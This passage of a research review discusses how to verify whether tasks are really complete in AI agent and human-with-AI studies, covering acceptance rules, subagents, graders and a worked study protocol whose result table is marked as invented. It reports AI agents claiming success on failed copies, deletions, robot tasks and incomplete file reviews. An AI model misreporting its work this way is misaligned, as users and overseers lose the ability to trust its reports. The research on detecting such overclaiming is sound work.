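There is better evidence for not letting whoever did the work decide whether it is complete. Orzechowski and colleagues compared five rules for accepting a task as complete. Seven AI models attempted each job eight times, for 56 attempts per condition. One job was the copying task and the other was to delete a file from every site, both within 30 seconds. In a third condition, the researchers slowed the transfer by 35 seconds, so every copy missed the deadline even though the service reported no fault.

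A separate program checked the storage sites every three seconds until the deadline. The agents couldn't see its results. The researchers then applied all five rules to the same attempts:

| Rule for accepting the task | Failed copies accepted (of 23) | Failed copies accepted, slowed transfer (of 56) | Failed deletions accepted (of 16) | Successful copies not accepted (of 33) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
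| The agent reports completion | 21 | 37 | 12 | 9 |
| No failed call or service alarm | 14 | 47 | 11 | 1 |
| An AI judge approves the transcript | 0 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| The state is right when the agent reports | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| The state is right at some check before the deadline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last row are true by definition, because Orzechowski and colleagues used that rule to decide which attempts had failed. Among the other rules, the AI judge accepted almost no failures, but it also approved fewer than half of the successful copies and none of the 40 successful deletions. Checking the final state once worked very well for copying but badly for deletion. A grader that runs only once can therefore be wrong when changes take time to spread through a system.

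Nineteen of the 23 failed copies never arrived, because the agent had either not started the transfer or sent it to the wrong target. The deadline was therefore not the main reason for the failures. Some agents gave the site's everyday name where the service required an internal code. The service accepted the request without reporting a problem, but did not transfer anything.

In further runs, the researchers enforced the last rule. When an attempt failed, the system called the agent again, waited longer or checked once more, depending on the likely cause. Of 112 copying attempts, 109 were accepted as complete and three were explicitly left unverified. Later checks contradicted none of the 109, but they tested the same condition as the original checks, the file's size, so a corrupted file of the right size would have passed every time.

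Enforcement raised spending on the AI model by 5 to 17% for the two models with billing records. The checking program used very little computing power. The larger burden is that someone has to define the complete required state before each task begins. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues give the example of an invoice record that exists but lacks required fields, which would pass a check that looks only for the record.

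A study with people could use the same rule. When a participant clicked "pass", the grader would run, and the session would stay open until the work passed or time ran out. None of the studies discussed here tested this. The rule would stop false verdicts from counting as completions, but each refusal would also give the participant a hint, and people could keep trying until flawed work passed the checks. Researchers should therefore keep the first verdict and the first grade. Orzechowski and colleagues did this with missed deadlines. At normal transfer speed, all 56 enforced copying tasks eventually succeeded, but 29 had failed at the first attempt.

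They also tested whether telling the agent the exact condition and deadline helps. In a same-day comparison, this reduced failed copies from 23 to 8 out of 56. Without the extra information, agents reported all 23 failures as complete, and with it they reported six of the eight as complete. Clear requirements thus prevented most of the false reports by preventing failures, but agents still usually reported success when the work failed.

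It might also help if someone else can check the result. That could be why Advani found false claims of success in only 3% of failures on the telecoms tasks. But those tasks may also have been easier, since agents failed only 11% of them, compared with 22% of the airline and shop tasks. A fair test would run the same tasks twice and vary only whether the customer can check the result.

### Changes that helped less than expected

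Dividing a long job among several agents improves the work more than it improves the agents' reports of it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* tested six models on its five file-review tasks, with 600 runs in which the agent had to hand parts of the job to other agents (subagents) and 600 in which it could not.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
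| Average share of files opened | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reviews, approximate number | 276 | 183 |
| Incomplete reviews that admitted the gap, approximate number | 66 | 12 |

With subagents, a user would have received fewer misleading reviews because more reviews were complete. But when a review was incomplete, the user would have been less likely to learn of the gap. This doesn't prove that subagents make an agent less honest, since the reviews that stayed incomplete may have come from different tasks or had smaller gaps. The main agent may also have lost track of what its subagents had skipped.

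Feedback on individual steps did even less in the robot experiments by Bai and colleagues, who added automatic checks on whether the robot had grasped or placed an object. When the agent received reports of failed actions, the share of failed episodes that ended in a claim of completion fell from 87.5% to 81.2%. Each condition had 60 episodes and 16 failures, so the difference is one episode, with 13 false claims instead of 14.

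In another condition, the system also retried failed actions automatically. The share fell further, to 75%, but the robot failed more often, and the number of false claims rose to 15. Only 2 of 32 retries corrected a failed grasp. The checks were fairly accurate, but they tested only single movements, so they could miss cases where the robot placed every block firmly but built the wrong house.

Training that rewards admissions of failure hasn't solved the problem either. The GPT-5.6 models had this training but gave misleading reports after 93.6% of incomplete reviews. No one ran the same test on copies of the models without the training, so it may have helped somewhat. Researchers who give participants a recent model still can't assume its reports are reliable.

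### Designing the study around the grade

Most of the weaknesses in TeamBench's pilot have fairly simple remedies:

| Design | What it changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Record a verdict in every arm | Researchers can compare false-accept rates with and without AI | One extra question per session |
| Replay the work at submission, in the original container | Lost files and different software no longer cause false failures | Containers must stay available until grading ends |
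| Log active time, checks and overrides | Researchers can separate careful approvals from quick clicks | Monitoring software and some loss of privacy |
| Hide the study arm from human graders | Graders' opinions of AI have less effect on the grades | Someone must remove clues from the work |
| Fix exclusions in advance | Researchers can't pick the filter that gives the best result | Some poor-quality sessions stay in |
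| Publish verdicts and grades together | Readers can calculate every error rate | Almost nothing |

The platform should not show the replay's result before the participant gives a verdict. For work that changes slowly, such as files copied between sites, the grader should check more than once.

Some studies can avoid the question of completion. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program, a script that further trains an AI model. METR randomly assigned each person to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Runs with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that runs with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

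A computer can measure how fast a training script runs, so nobody has to declare the task finished. The measurement is useful only if the faster script still trains the model properly, which requires a separate check.

This design also avoids asking anyone to work without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that this condition had kept developers away from METR's second experiment. When everyone has an AI system, however, the study shows only how much better one system is than the other, not how much either helps compared with no AI. METR's limit on active time may also avoid the second experiment's problem with unreliable time records.

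The LessWrong forum post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes estimating how long each task would take a person without AI, instead of using a control group, and then having engineers do the tasks with each new AI system. The estimated cost is about $10,000 per system for 50 tasks of roughly an hour each. That is cheap, but the result depends on the time estimates, and METR's 2025 trial showed that experts can badly misjudge AI's effect on working time.

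Experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that an AI system can change during a study, which a good grader can't fix. One expert noticed that the same model refused more requests after an update, and suggested that results from before and after such a change aren't comparable. Researchers can ask the provider to keep one version available, though the provider may not agree.

Participants assigned to work without AI may use it anyway. The experts suggested restricted laptops, blocked websites and an "amnesty" after the study, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without a penalty. An amnesty removes a reason to lie, but the admissions are still self-reports. Dropping everyone who confesses can bias the comparison, because people who struggle with the task may be the most tempted to cheat. Researchers should publish the result with and without these participants.

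One expert told Paskov and colleagues that model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model and its tests, often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week. STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard, sets out what developers should disclose about evaluations in their model reports, with an initial focus on chemical and biological benchmarks. A study of completed tasks would also need to report who gave each verdict, what that person could see and run, and how many verdicts are missing.

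### A worked protocol for two groups

Suppose researchers want to know whether an AI agent helps people deal with the shop's broken pipeline. Each participant has to repair the pipeline and write a one-page memo that tells the manager what went wrong, which orders are missing and what staff should do about them. A script can grade the repair but not the quality of the memo.

Before recruiting anyone, the researchers write the pipeline's ten requirements and a grader that covers all of them, and they test the grader on solutions they know to be right or wrong. They also publish their analysis plan. The main result will be the difference in pass/fail grades between the two groups. They will exclude only sessions that never started because of a technical fault. People who give up stay in the analysis, and the grader runs on whatever files they left.

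The researchers then recruit 200 people and ask each one, before assignment, to agree to work with or without AI, whichever they are assigned. They report how many refuse. A computer assigns 100 people to each group and balances the groups by experience with AI. Groups of this size are large enough for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the pass rate from 30% to 50%. Everyone works for up to two hours on a laptop that blocks other AI services, and the group with AI uses one fixed version of the model. At $50 an hour, participants' basic pay would total $20,000, though METR's experience with that rate suggests the researchers may have to pay more.

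The end of each session goes as follows:

1. The participant submits the repair, and the platform saves a snapshot of the whole container.
2. The participant gives a verdict on the repair and the probability that it passes. Both groups judge their own work.
3. A random half of each group fills in the form with evidence on each requirement, which includes "not checked" as an answer. They can run tests in a disposable copy.
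4. Everyone gives a second verdict.
5. The grader runs in the original container, and the participant doesn't see the result.

The main analysis uses the first verdict because half of the participants have seen the form before they give the second. If the form helps, the false-accept rate should fall more between the two verdicts among participants who filled it in than among those who didn't. This comparison tests one of the untested proposals without recruiting more participants. Participants earn a small bonus based on the accuracy of the first probability they state, and they earn nothing extra for reporting a pass.

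The results might look like this. The numbers are invented:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict "pass", passes the grader | 27 | 44 |
| Verdict "pass", fails the grader | 28 | 36 |
| Verdict "fail", passes the grader | 3 | 2 |
| Verdict "fail", fails the grader | 37 | 13 |
| Gave up without a verdict, fails the grader | 5 | 5 |
| **Passes according to participants** | **55** | **80** |
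| **Passes according to the grader** | **30** | **46** |

AI access raised the pass rate by 16 percentage points according to the grader (95% interval about 3 to 29) and by 25 points according to participants. The participants' estimate was nine points too high because people with AI approved 73% of their failing work, compared with 43% for people without it. With only the participants' verdicts, the researchers could not have detected this error.

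The memo needs human graders, but the researchers can make part of the grading more objective by planting facts that a good memo should contain. The pipeline's records might show the day the rows began to disappear, the number of missing orders and the supplier whose orders arrive garbled. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* used planted defects in a similar way. Its researchers first confirmed that a model reported each defect when it saw the relevant files, and didn't report it after they removed the defect. In the memo study, the researchers could test the planted facts on a few people outside the main experiment.

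Planted facts don't show whether the memo is clear or its advice sensible, so two experts also judge independently whether they would send it to the manager without changes. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six AI models for the research group Epoch AI on real tasks from its own work. Hong used a comparable standard, the one Epoch sets for its employees, and none of the models met it. Such a standard is easy to understand, but it depends on what one organisation expects, so the researchers should publish examples of memos that just pass and just fail.

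The experts don't know which group a memo came from or what its writer thought of it. An assistant removes names and leftover text from AI conversations. The style may still reveal whether the writer had AI, so each expert also guesses which group the memo came from. If much more than half the guesses are right, the blinding has failed, and the researchers should report that. At ten minutes per reading, 200 memos with two experts each would take about 67 hours. If that is too much, the experts can grade a random sample from each group.

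Before the experts see the memo, each writer answers the same question about sending it, so the researchers can compare the writer's verdict with the experts' grades as they did for the pipeline. If the experts often disagree, the researchers should publish a separate attestation gap for each expert, because a writer whose verdict matches that of one expert out of two hasn't clearly overstated anything.
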